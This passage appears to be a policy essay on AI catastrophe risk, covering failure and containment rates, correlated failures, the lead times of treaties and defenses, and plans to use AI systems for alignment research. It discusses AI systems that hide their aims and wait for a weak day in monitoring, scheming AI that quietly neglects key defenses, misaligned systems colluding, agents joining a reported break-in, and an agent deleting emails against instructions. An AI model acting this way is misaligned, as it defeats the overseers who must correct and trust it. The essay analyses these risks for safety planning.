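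Suppose people put AI systems to a number of high-stakes uses each year, such as running a hospital's network for a week. The yearly risk of catastrophe is roughly

risk = N × p × c

where N is the number of uses, p is the chance that the system fails in any one use, and c is the chance that a failure becomes a catastrophe. Alignment lowers p, while defense and resilience lower c.

Suppose an AI system is used 10,000 times a year and the tolerated risk of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 per year. If one failure in 100 becomes a catastrophe, the system may fail at most once in 100,000 uses. If society contains failures well enough that only one in 10,000 does, the system may fail once in 1,000 uses, a hundred times as often.

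| Chance that a failure becomes a catastrophe | Permitted failure rate | Failures a year | Tests without a failure needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 3,000 |

The last column gives the number of consecutive tests a system would have to pass for its developer to be 95% confident that it meets the permitted rate. A lower reliability requirement is therefore easier to check as well as to meet, if the tests resemble real use and the system does not behave better because it recognizes them.

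The difficulty is then to show that society contains 9,999 out of every 10,000 failures. If a country had ten failures a year and contained all of them for a decade, those 100 successes would show only that c, the chance that a failure is not contained, is probably below 3%. Showing in the same way that c is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 contained failures, or 3,000 years at that rate.

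Defenders can reduce the amount of testing needed by testing each layer separately. If each of two layers stops 99 of every 100 failures that reach it, only one in 10,000 gets past both. About 300 successful drills per layer would support those figures. But the two rates can be multiplied only if the second layer works just as well when the first has failed.

Existing measures of resilience are much cruder than this. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring countries on indicators such as medical stockpiles and how quickly organizations install software patches. When the researchers tried the framework on Australia, they found gaps worth fixing, including in health stockpiles, but could not say whether the country was resilient enough because there was no standard to compare it with. They found a useful index for health security but none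 as detailed for cybersecurity.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, since there is no record of similar events to count and no precise model to calculate from. This is a good reason not to believe any particular figure. But the relationship between the factors holds whatever the true values are, and their own case for resilience relies on that relationship.

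### Flaws that many copies share

The formula treats each failure as a separate event. Suppose 1,000 copies of a system are running and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day, so one fails per day on average. If the copies fail independently, the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is about one in nine million. If a single flaw makes them all fail together, all 1,000 fail about once in 1,000 days. The average is the same in both cases, but responders who can handle one failure a day can't handle 1,000 at once.

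A shared flaw can also disable the defenses. A company might use the same model to manage its servers, to sort its security alerts and to review what the other copies do. If the model misreads some unusual input, all three jobs go wrong together. The formula needs another term for this:

risk = N × p × c + q × s

Here q is the chance that such a shared failure happens during the year, and s is the chance that it ends in catastrophe. If s is one half and the tolerated risk is still 1 in 1,000, then q must stay below 1 in 500, however good the other defenses are. Even if q is 1 in 1,000, shared failures would use up half of the tolerated risk, and the permitted rate of ordinary failures would drop from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. If q is 1 in 100, shared failures alone would create five times the tolerated risk.

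The break-in at Hugging Face shows that AI systems can fail together. OpenAI says several of its models were involved, and METR found about 700 agents took part in the attack. The agents may have joined because of a common flaw in training or because they influenced one another. The difference matters little for the formula, because in both cases one failure made others much more likely.

Concentration also matters in ordinary software. A single operator handles a huge share of India's everyday payments, and in spring 2025 the system failed four times in under three weeks, according to the Hindustan Times opinion column *Microsoft to FAA outage highlights the perils*. Each failure disrupts street vendors and large retailers at the same time.

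Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about AI. An agent that controlled almost every consumer device could cause catastrophic data loss, and they regard the concentration of control as a bigger problem than the accident. They propose spreading control across many systems and regulators. Suppose ten companies each supply a tenth of the market, and each system has a 1 in 500 chance a year of a serious shared flaw. Such failures would be about ten times as frequent as with one supplier, but each would affect only a tenth of users, and the other users' defenses would keep working. If that cut s from one half to 1 in 100, the yearly risk would fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000.

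This works only if the ten systems have different flaws. In a LessWrong discussion of Buterin's ideas, Abram Demski doubts that they would, arguing that even hundreds of leading AI companies would train their systems with similar methods and data. Buying from several suppliers may therefore protect a country less than it seems to. Defenses without AI, such as air filters and offline backups, can't share a model's flaw.

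### Honest mistakes

Resilience can replace reliability most easily when a system's errors are accidental. TMTPost (2026) describes two cases from early 2026. Summer Yue, who directs AI safety and alignment in Meta's superintelligence team, told an agent to confirm before acting, but it deleted more than 200 of her emails anyway. A Chinese developer permanently lost project files when a space in a file path led a coding tool to delete the wrong files. Recent backups would have reduced both losses to a nuisance, even if the tools made such mistakes often.

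Mistakes like these fit the formula well, because a clumsy agent is no more likely to delete files on the day the backup fails than on any other day. They fit it less well where systems depend tightly on one another. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that in complex systems with little slack, small failures combine in ways nobody can foresee, so some accidents are inevitable. Microsoft's early account of its worldwide email outage on November 12, 2026, matches this pattern. A software bug, extra traffic and a shortage of working servers combined, and the company could probably have managed any one of them alone.

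Jackson (2026), in the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects "normal AI accidents" for the same reason. He also counts the cost of smaller accidents, which the formula leaves out. In the example above, better containment lets the number of failures rise from one every ten years to ten a year. Even if none of the ten is a catastrophe, at $50 million each they would cost $500 million a year. Jackson wants companies and countries to compare the benefits of AI with the total cost of its accidents, including the small ones. A company that did so might demand much better reliability than the risk of catastrophe alone requires.

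### Crime

When a criminal uses an AI system to do harm, the system may be working as its user intends, so society's defenses have to address harm that alignment to the user cannot prevent. Narayanan and Kapoor think that training models to refuse harmful requests will always be unreliable, because a model often lacks the information to determine what a request is for. A persuasive email written for a fraud may look the same as one written for a marketing campaign. The fraud is harmful because of the rest of the criminal's plan, which the model has no access to.

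The formula is less reassuring about criminals than about accidents, because a criminal can try again. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts causes one is nearly 10%. AI makes attempts easier, and criminals learn from the ones that fail. Defenders therefore have to make each attempt less likely to succeed as the number of attempts grows.

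In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor use the history of computer security to argue that defenders can benefit more than attackers from tools available to both. For years, automated tools have found software flaws faster than any person could. Attackers could get them freely, but defenders had better access to their own systems, so the tools came to serve mainly defense. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with limiting who can get powerful AI, which depends on a single chokepoint. A breakthrough that made training cheaper could remove that chokepoint, and they think open-weight models already trail the best closed ones by only months.

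They admit that the earlier transition was painful. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended today. Resilience requires many agencies and organizations to work together, and governments have a poor record of funding it. Their history also concerns damage that people could repair, so it is less reassuring about a crime that a society could not recover from, such as the release of a very deadly engineered virus. For such crimes, limits on the most dangerous models still matter, even if they give defenders only a few more months.

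### Systems that hide their aims

A system that hides its aims can choose when to fail. Suppose a company's defenses would let only one failure in 10,000 become a catastrophe on a normal day, but one in ten on the single day each year when it replaces its monitoring software. An accidental failure rarely falls on that day, so its chance of becoming a catastrophe, averaged over the year, is about 1 in 2,700. A system that waits for that day has a one in ten chance, so defenders have to judge their protection against such a system by the worst day of the year.

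All copies of the system would probably share the hidden aim, so this is also a shared flaw. If people have used the system to build their defenses, it may know the weak points or have left some of its own. Daniel Kokotajlo raises this problem in his reply to Buterin, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). Kokotajlo co-wrote AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which one company's misaligned AI wins the trust of business and government leaders and then kills nearly everyone. He imagines that AI running many impressive defensive projects while neglecting the few that would stop it. He doubts that people would notice, because they would not agree on which projects mattered.

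Tom Davidson, another participant in the discussion, is more hopeful. He suggests that a company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and have human experts draw up their own list. If the experts found a great idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence that the AI was holding back, and the company could train it to stop. Davidson concedes that companies probably wouldn't put in this much effort. His method also requires people to recognize the important ideas themselves, which gets harder as the AI gets further ahead of them.

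Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. They expect a system to earn trust in minor jobs before anyone gives it important ones, and they note that defenders can examine its internals and use other AI systems to look for deception. Giving a system responsibility gradually would catch clumsy deception, but not a system that behaves well until it has enough power, so their argument depends on how well defenders become able to examine a system's internals.

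Strong defenses still help against an AI system with a hidden aim. They may force the system to wait longer before it can expect to succeed, which gives people more chances to discover the aim. They allow a lower level of alignment only as long as some of them do not depend on that system.

### Systems more capable than all defenders

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin disputes that a powerful misaligned AI would win easily, arguing that a world with technology as advanced as the scenario's would also have much better defenses. He writes, in a passage Kokotajlo quotes, that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings.

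Kokotajlo agrees that a friendly AI nearly as capable as a hostile one could block any particular attack, such as a bioweapon, but he doubts that there would be one. He expects power to be too concentrated by then and thinks a six-month lead might be decisive. He would feel better if several companies were within three months of the frontier, but at least one of them would need an aligned AI, and he expects that aligning a system would set a company back by more than three months. Davidson replies that a takeover would require physical infrastructure that takes years to build, so a six-month lead may not matter much.

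Neither can settle this with evidence, because nobody has observed such a system. But they agree that the defense works only if the second-strongest AI is trustworthy. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, adds that if all the strongest systems are misaligned, they may cooperate against people and share the gains. So even Buterin's optimistic case requires at least one AI near the frontier to be aligned.

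Kokotajlo's rule is that people may be able to live with misaligned AI systems as long as they aren't the most powerful ones. The formula gives the same result. If nobody can stop a system, c is close to 1, and keeping the yearly risk to 1 in 1,000 requires a chance of at most 1 in 1,000 that the system turns against people that year. Defenses that would stop it one time in five relax the requirement only to 1 in 800.

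Some resilience measures might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor place releasing models openly and spreading AI widely among defenders in this group, and distinguish them from measures that help whatever AI turns out to be, such as early warning systems. They would cautiously pursue both kinds for now and be ready to change course. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on LessWrong, rejects their premise that AI is a normal technology but agrees that defenses must not slow down while attackers speed up.

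Buterin, one of the main advocates of defense, has found the argument from short timelines the most compelling objection to his approach. If superintelligence is only years away, building good things is not enough, and somebody also has to slow down dangerous ones. Where defenses are insufficient, he turns to coordination, starting with legal liability for harm. If that proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips could carry a component that stops them unless three international bodies all sign a permit each week, and each permit would have to cover all the chips at once.

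### Whether better protection invites more risk

The formula assumes that the number of uses stays the same when defenses improve. But people who feel safer may take more risks. If better containment lowers c a hundredfold and people respond by using AI a hundred times as often, the total risk doesn't change, and the permitted failure rate goes back to 1 in 100,000.

In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman made a famous argument of this kind about the safety equipment, such as seat belts, that American law had begun to require in cars. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without this equipment. Peltzman concluded that the rules had not reduced deaths, because drivers responded by taking more risks. Some of his data suggested that fewer people died inside cars but more pedestrians were killed.

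Later studies are mixed. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) compared seat belt use across the United States and found that belts reduced deaths, but by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant sign that people drove more carelessly when wearing belts. Clifford Winston, Vikram Maheshri and Fred Mannering (2006) found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, and suggested that drivers used the extra safety to travel faster. The results may differ because drivers can feel better brakes and use them to go faster, while a belt only helps after a crash.

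There are decades of accident records for drivers but only a few recorded incidents for AI companies. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI reduced its models' safeguards for a test that it believed was isolated from the internet. This looks a little like a driver relying on good brakes, though OpenAI also had the ordinary reason of wanting to measure what the models could do.

Some of the extra use would be deliberate. Bernardi and colleagues say one benefit of adaptation is that society could use AI more widely and release more models openly. Drivers likewise gain by arriving sooner. Problems arise when others bear the risk, as pedestrians did in Peltzman's data and Hugging Face did in July.

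Liability can shift some of that cost back. Buterin would place it mainly on users, and perhaps on the owners of any equipment that an AI system takes over in the course of causing a catastrophe, to give those owners a reason to secure it. But a company can't pay out more than it owns, so liability deters the largest harms least. To keep better defenses from leading to more risk-taking, a regulator would have to limit the total risk, for instance by requiring a lower failure rate as the number of high-stakes uses grows.

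## Lead times of alignment research, treaties and defenses

Agreements, defenses and alignment methods help only if they are ready before the AI systems they are meant for. In July 2026, Altman suggested pacing AI development to give society time to harden, Axios reported. How much time is enough depends on lead times, meaning how long each piece of work takes from its start until it is in effect. Some defenses take weeks, while one well-known treaty is still not in force 72 years after a government first proposed it.

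### Treaties

The table compares four international agreements with the European Union's AI Act, which works much like a domestic law.

| Agreement | Start | Signed or adopted | In force | Start to signing | Signing to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | October 1958, Irish draft resolution | July 1968 | March 1970 | 9.7 years | 1.7 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | About 1980, negotiations begin | January 1993 | April 1997 | About 12 years | 4.3 years |
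| Montreal Protocol | 1981, decision to draft a convention | September 1987 | January 1989 | About 6 years | 1.3 years |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | April 1954, Indian proposal | September 1996 | Not in force | 42.5 years | 30 years so far |
| EU AI Act | April 2021, Commission proposal | May 2024 | August 2024 | 3.1 years | 0.2 years |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, began with a modest request in 1958, when Ireland's foreign minister asked for a UN commission to recommend measures (Aiken, 1958, *Press Release containing a Speech by Minister of External Affairs Frank Aiken*). By 1961 the UN General Assembly had endorsed the core of the later bargain, according to *Treaty on the non-proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1977), an account by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. States with nuclear weapons would not hand them over, and the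 others would not acquire them. Governments took seven more years to produce a treaty they could sign.

The Chemical Weapons Convention took 12 years to negotiate, by UNODA's count. It entered into force 180 days after the 65th country ratified it.

The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, was quicker. Two chemists published a warning about the chemicals in 1974, and the UN's environment program decided in 1981 to draft a convention, according to IISD's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2025). The 1985 convention contained no binding limits, and the protocol added them two and a half years later. The Government of Canada's *Protecting the ozone layer* attributes the difficult early talks to poor understanding of the risk and doubts about the available technology.

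These totals include both work and waiting. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a halt to nuclear testing in 1954, but the negotiations that produced the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty lasted only about three years, according to *Happy Birthday CTBT* by the CTBTO, the organization that prepares for the treaty's entry into force. The treaty needs ratification by 44 named countries to enter into force. Nine of those ratifications, including the ones from the United States, Russia and China, were still missing in September 2025 (CTBTO, 2025). Even so, CTBTO (2026) credits the treaty and its monitoring system with helping to create a strong norm against testing.

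Governments that want an agreement can conclude one quickly, but disputes over inspections can delay it for years. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline* records that American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow on July 15, 1963, and initialed the partial test ban ten days later. It was in force by October 11. They had been talking on and off since 1958, and they succeeded only after dropping underground tests from the ban, because they could not agree on inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to cap the size of underground tests, but that treaty entered into force only in December 1990, after they had negotiated stronger verification.

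A law within one jurisdiction can also take years. The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027, 6.6 years after the proposal, and those for high-risk systems built into products from August 2028, 7.3 years after it.

### AI progress during a negotiation

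If the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 64 during a two-year negotiation. Systems that could do a working week's task when the talks opened would be replaced by ones that could do more than a year's work by the time the talks closed. METR's estimates of the doubling time have varied, and the growth depends heavily on which one is right.

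| Doubling time | Growth in two years | Growth in 326 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (METR, November 2026) | About 100 times | 8 times |
| 4 months | 64 times | 6 times |
| 131 days (METR, models from 2023 on) | 48 times | 6 times |
| 196 days (METR, whole series to January 2026) | 13 times | 3 times |

The 326 days in the last column are the time it took to get the first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine authorized.

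All these figures assume that a past trend continues, and METR's newer tasks favor work with checkable answers. An error in the level of the trend would matter less than an error in its speed. If real tasks are so much harder than METR's that every time horizon is four times too long, AI systems would make up the difference in eight months at a four-month doubling time. But if the doubling time is 196 days, time horizons would grow 13-fold in two years instead of 64-fold. Even then, negotiators would sign a text about systems far stronger than those they knew when they began.

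### Defenses

Repairing software is quick compared with negotiating a treaty, but most organizations don't do it immediately. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organizations took about 55 days after a patch became available to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be using. About 8% were still unfixed after a year. Microsoft released a patch for a Windows flaw on March 14, 2017. On May 12, 59 days later, the WannaCry worm used that flaw to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals.

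If society needs a year to fix nearly all the flaws that a new model can exploit, and the length of tasks that leading models can handle doubles every four months, that length will have grown eightfold by the time the fixes are done. Defenders would always be preparing for an older level of capability unless someone held back newer models, which is Altman's argument for pacing.

Factories can raise the output of simple protective equipment quickly. In February 2020, China increased its daily production of face masks about twelvefold, to 116 million. Only about 1.7 million of those were N95 respirators, which need a special filter fabric, and the machines that make that fabric can take months to build. A stockpile avoids this delay. Portable filters can clean indoor air quickly, but improving ventilation across a city is slow. Ventilation equipment in large buildings often lasts 15 to 20 years,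 so upgrades will take about that long if owners make them only when they replace the equipment.

Vaccine development has become much faster. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus on January 11, 2020, and Britain authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine 326 days later, on December 2. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a new drug typically takes 7 to 8 years to pass through the regulatory pipeline. In 2021 the G7 countries backed a goal of having vaccines ready for wide use within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. Most of the time saved would have to come from testing and manufacturing, since Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within a few days of seeing the sequence. An AI system that designed vaccines instantly would have saved less than 1% of the 326 days. The 326 days also exclude years of earlier research on related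 viruses and on the technology behind the vaccine.

AI chips with built-in inspection features would be among the slowest measures to put in place. Designing strong protection takes several years, and large cloud companies' depreciation schedules suggest they expect servers to last about five or six years. New chips would still make up most of the world's computing power well before the old ones wore out. If the total doubles every year, chips installed in the last two years provide three-quarters of it. Inspectors would have to check the remaining quarter some other way, and that quarter is as large as the whole world's computing power two years earlier.

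### Alignment research

Alignment methods have gone from first paper to use at different speeds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, published by Christiano, Leike and colleagues in June 2017, described training a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human choices between pairs of short video clips of its movements. Four and a half years later, in January 2022, OpenAI made language models trained on human preferences the default for its business customers. Anthropic released Claude about three months after its December 2022 paper on training a model against written principles, though it had been working on the method before it published. A 2018 proposal to have two AI systems debate while a person judges has still not become a standard way to train deployed models.

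We can't use these dates to predict how long the rest of alignment will take. The first two methods are well known because they worked, and counting only them leaves out ideas that failed or are still waiting. The dates also measure how long developers took to adopt a method after somebody had thought of it. A vaccine maker knows the steps ahead and roughly how long a trial lasts, but nobody has such a list for aligning systems far smarter than people, and the paper from which we would measure the lead time may not exist yet. Similarly, Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and nobody in 1900 could have known that a reported proof would come in 2026. Some alignment research also takes time that adding researchers can't shorten.

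We can say how far along a treaty is and sometimes when it could be ready, but for alignment we can only say how much time researchers will have before a certain kind of system arrives.

### The critical path of a verified agreement

Some steps in a project can happen at the same time, while others can't start until earlier ones finish. The critical path is the chain of dependent steps that takes the longest, and it sets the shortest possible time for the whole project. If a roast takes 90 minutes and the potatoes take 40, dinner takes 90 minutes, and cooking the potatoes faster won't make it ready sooner.

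The next table does the same for a verified agreement between two countries to limit AI training. The durations are invented but roughly in line with the history above. The two-year negotiation is a little shorter than the Montreal Protocol's, and the nine-month ratification falls between the partial test ban's two months and the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 20.

| Step | Months | Has to follow | Earliest finish |
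|---|---|---|---|
| A. Design and test inspection devices | 18 | Nothing | Month 18 |
| B. Both countries examine and approve them | 6 | A | Month 24 |
| C. Make and install them | 12 | B | Month 36 |
| D. Negotiate the text | 24 | Nothing | Month 24 |
| E. Ratify it | 9 | D | Month 33 |
| F. Hire and train inspectors | 9 | D | Month 33 |
| G. Carry out the first full inspection | 6 | C, E and F | Month 42 |

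The critical path is A → B → C → G, which takes 18 + 6 + 12 + 6 = 42 months. The diplomatic steps finish three months before the devices are in place, so faster diplomacy wouldn't bring the agreement forward. Starting the engineering earlier would, but only until diplomacy becomes the slower path.

| Change | Months from the start of talks |
|---|---|
| None | 42 |
| Negotiate the text in 12 months | 42 |
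| Start on the devices 12 months before the talks | 39 |
| Both | 30 |
| Start on the devices only after negotiators finish the text | 66 |

Either change alone saves at most three months, but both together save a year. The last row shows what happens if governments order the tools only after they have a deal. This takes three years longer than the best case, or nine doublings at four months each.

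A real project would be harder to plan. The 18 months for the devices could easily become 30, because engineers have tested most of the methods only in simulations or on single chips. When two paths are nearly the same length, a small delay can change which one is critical, so planners have to watch both.

### Starting the slow work first

The latest date to start work on a measure is the date people need it minus its lead time. Suppose dangerous AI systems will arrive in January 2030. Engineers have to start by July 2027 on devices that take 30 months, but officials can wait until October 2029 to start on an emergency rule that takes three months. The devices should come first even if the rule would do ten times as much good, because they won't be ready in time if engineers start late, while the rule can wait. The choice is harder if the same few people would have to do both, but most people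 who build devices don't write rules.

According to a 1959 United Nations document, Ireland similarly held that limits on the spread of nuclear weapons could not wait for a general disarmament settlement, which might take many years. If more countries got the bomb in the meantime, the disarmament talks might become pointless. For AI, Lifland and colleagues want governments to act now to keep the amount of "dark compute", meaning chips outside the monitoring of any agreement, small. Every year without good records adds chips that inspectors would later have to find.

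The argument has limits because nobody knows when the dangerous systems will arrive. Leaving even a rule that takes three months to put in place until the last three months is therefore risky. If the systems arrive in 2028, work that takes five years won't help, and the effort is better spent on faster measures such as patches, masks and domestic limits. The AI Futures Project's forecasts for fully automated coding range from 2027 to 2030, which leaves open both arrival by 2028 and later arrival.

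Starting early can also mean preparing for the wrong danger. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take, so a law written then might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real problems. He refers to the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that a technology's effects often cannot be foreseen until it is too late to manage them easily. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure rules first. Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules and worries that governments are at least a year behind. The risk of preparing for the wrong danger is lower for measures that would be useful against many dangers, such as an inventory of chips or trained inspectors, than for detailed limits on particular models.

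### What shortens lead times

Domestic rules avoid the slowest step, getting another country to agree. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could already make American companies pace AI development with "essentially no further preparation and little setup time", although their better-designed rules would take longer. They recommend deciding now who the auditors will be and what access they will have. Agreeing on the same auditors with China would be harder.

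Some of these rules may need legislation from Congress, which can take several years. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, note that bills on reporting AI incidents have stalled there, and that the main federal agency for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China has no specialized central body for AI safety, and several ministries share oversight. Lee and Hedlin expect binding, verifiable agreements between the two countries to take a long time, and they want domestic reforms to go ahead in the meantime. The planned channel for reporting incidents depends on these reforms, because a government can't pass on reports that its companies don't have to make.

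Governments can also prepare an agreement before a crisis makes them want one. The 1985 ozone convention committed 28 countries to share information and allowed the UN's environment program to start negotiating limits. Two months later, scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole. According to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*, the earlier agreement made immediate action possible. Diplomats still needed more than two years to write the limits, but the convention had already settled who would hold the talks.

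The Montreal Protocol also saves time by letting its members speed up the phase-out of a chemical they already control without sending the change back to every country for ratification. An AI agreement would probably need a similar clause, because a fixed limit could be out of date before it took effect.

Preparation can also continue after signing. Stock records in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* that a commission began setting up the inspection agency on February 8, 1993, 26 days after the treaty opened for signature. The agency formally came into being when the treaty entered into force four years later. The equivalent in the invented schedule above is training the inspectors while the two countries ratify. If they waited for ratification to start training, it would end in month 42 instead of 33, and the first inspection would take place in month 48.

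Lifland and colleagues think equipment that limits data centers to serving users could let countries set up an agreement faster and avoid shutting down most of their AI chips, but someone would have to develop the equipment beforehand.

Defenders can gain time if they get a new capability before attackers do. Security researchers already give defenders this kind of head start. Google's Project Zero normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Google researchers told Intel about the Meltdown flaw in June 2017, which gave companies about seven months to prepare fixes before the public learned of it in January 2018. The flaw became public several days earlier than planned because outsiders had begun to guess what the fixes were for.

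An AI developer can do the same by letting software makers, banks and hospitals use a new model to find their own weaknesses before its general release. Open-weight models like GLM-5.2 have trailed closed models by about 4 to 7 months at hacking. If defenders got the new model three months early, they would have about 7 to 10 months before one that hacks equally well was freely available. At the speeds Verizon measured, that is enough time to fix more than half of the known flaws, but not all.

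Better AI would not speed up software repairs much by itself, because finding flaws is rarely the slow part. If defenders need 10 days to find a flaw and 55 to install the repair, a model that finds the flaw in one day cuts the total from 65 days to 56. Automatic updates would save more time by shortening installation. Small organizations may also be the last to get access to such models, although many of them run the oldest software.

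Giving defenders early access to a model protects against people who get it later, but not against the developer's own agents while defenders are preparing. OpenAI's internal research model was mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened before any public release of the model.

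## Using AI systems to align their successors

Nobody can say how long alignment research will take, but AI systems might shorten it by doing much of the work, since developers can run thousands of copies of a system day and night. The proposal is to use systems that are safe enough today to find out how to make the next generation safe, and then to use that generation for the one after it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from AISI, describe a typical version before criticizing it:

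1. Developers build AI agents that can do practical alignment work, such as writing code, running experiments and designing tests. They confirm that these agents are not scheming, meaning secretly pursuing a goal of their own.
2. The agents and human researchers look for ways to align the next generation.
3. They combine the results into an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely it is that the next generation is not scheming.
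4. If that looks likely enough, developers deploy the next generation, which joins the research on its own successor.
5. The agents take over more of the research each time. Once they outperform people at all of it, people hand over the main responsibility.

The plan depends on small increases in capability from one system to the next. A system may be able to align a slightly stronger successor even if it cannot align a superintelligence directly.

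In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith proposes an intermediate target called an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that can safely do all the mental work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that it can't be harder to build than an aligned superintelligence and is probably much easier. People could also keep supervising it, so building it doesn't mean handing over control.

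### Carlsmith's two loops

In a 2025 essay on using AI for AI safety, Carlsmith names three "security factors" that determine whether people can develop AI safely. For a driver on an icy road, the rough equivalents are fitting better tires, watching the road and braking.

- Safety progress is the ability to develop stronger AI without losing control of it.
- Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous the next step would be.
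- Capability restraint is the ability to hold back when safety requires it.

AI systems could run alignment experiments, write and grade safety tests, or help negotiators find deals that both sides prefer to racing. Carlsmith thinks forecasting is especially suitable work for AI systems because developers can eventually check forecasts against events, measure the AI's skill and train it to improve.

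AI also speeds up the development of stronger AI, which Carlsmith calls the capability loop. In the safety loop, AI that people can use safely strengthens the three factors, which lets people safely use stronger AI. The safety loop has to outpace or restrain the capability loop. Carlsmith is most worried about a world in which AI does most of the capabilities research while alignment research is still limited by how fast people can work.

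A commenter on the essay objected that it leaves unclear whose loops it describes. A company might be able to safely deploy far less with its actual staff and procedures than it could if it did everything right. Companies also differ, and a disaster at the least careful one could harm everybody. Carlsmith replied that he had deliberately simplified the picture. The objection still matters for strategy, because a safety loop inside one careful company doesn't protect anyone from a careless competitor. Other companies would have to adopt its methods or slow down.

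### When to spend limited restraint

Carlsmith's "sweet spot" is the range of capability in which AI can do a great deal for safety but cannot yet overpower people. He argues that if the world can sustain only a limited amount of restraint, the sweet spot is a good time to use it. Suppose today's AI makes alignment researchers 1.2 times as productive as they would be without AI, and AI in the sweet spot would make them five times as productive. A one-year pause would yield 1.2 years' worth of unassisted research now and five years' worth in the sweet spot. Waiting until after the sweet spot might yield still more, but the researchers would be working with systems that could take power if they chose to.

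Carlsmith has other doubts about this argument, besides the possibility that early restraint makes later restraint easier. He sees why people would distrust a plan to race to the brink and stop at the last second, since the race builds momentum and the people in charge may not stop in time, or even know when they have reached the sweet spot. Pausing there is also more dangerous than pausing earlier, because the defenses may be all that keeps the systems from overpowering people, and the systems could speed up capabilities research if anyone used them for it.

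In his later essay on restraint, Carlsmith prefers a series of gates, where developers would have to meet a safety standard before each new level of capability. Officials would adjust the standard if secret projects were catching up. He warns against thinking of restraint as one big pause during which researchers solve alignment.

How long such restraint could last depends partly on progress in algorithms, which is much harder to inspect than chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up after 3.3 halvings, or about 27 months. One with a hundredth would need about 53 months. Progress might slow during a pause, since researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, or speed up if AI did the research. He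 concludes that a large coalition could probably hold back the most dangerous systems for a few years, but doubts it could do so for decades.

Carlsmith thinks the main use for a pause is automated alignment research, because human researchers alone would probably need far longer to solve a hard version of the alignment problem. An agreement to pause would have to leave researchers enough computing power and capable enough models for this work.

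The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that if safe superintelligence would greatly extend people's lives, those alive today should want only a short delay in building it, perhaps a few years at most, because people die while they wait. On this view, the right length of delay depends on how fast the danger falls with each year of waiting, rather than how large it is at the start. Carlsmith puts the average person's chance of dying in a given year at about 0.75%, and the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1%. A year of delay would then be worthwhile if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight one gives future generations. He thinks alignment research could easily achieve this for several years, though maybe not for decades. If AI makes the research faster, the early years of a pause become more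 valuable, and further delay probably stops being worthwhile sooner.

### Conditions for the loop to work

The starting system has to be trustworthy enough to help check its successor, which will in turn help check the next. If each handover had a 95% chance of going right, ten in a row would have about a 60% chance. At 99% each, the chance would be about 90%. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that handovers fail independently. In practice, one failure could cause others, since a scheming system might help its successor hide its aims. People have the best chance of stopping the problem at the beginning, when they can still check most of the work themselves. Bowkis and colleagues do allow for a starting system that sometimes games a test, provided it has no hidden plan.

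Gains in alignment also have to keep up with growth in capability. If a new generation arrives every four months and aligning it takes six, alignment falls two months further behind with each generation, and a two-month pause each time would prevent this. If AI help cuts the alignment work to three months, developers don't need to pause. But if the same help also shortens the time between generations to two months, they have to pause for one month each time. As in the earlier example of alignment and restraint reinforcing each other, the outcome depends on the rates.

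People also have to be able to tell good research from bad. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how hard it is to check:

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example |
|---|---|---|
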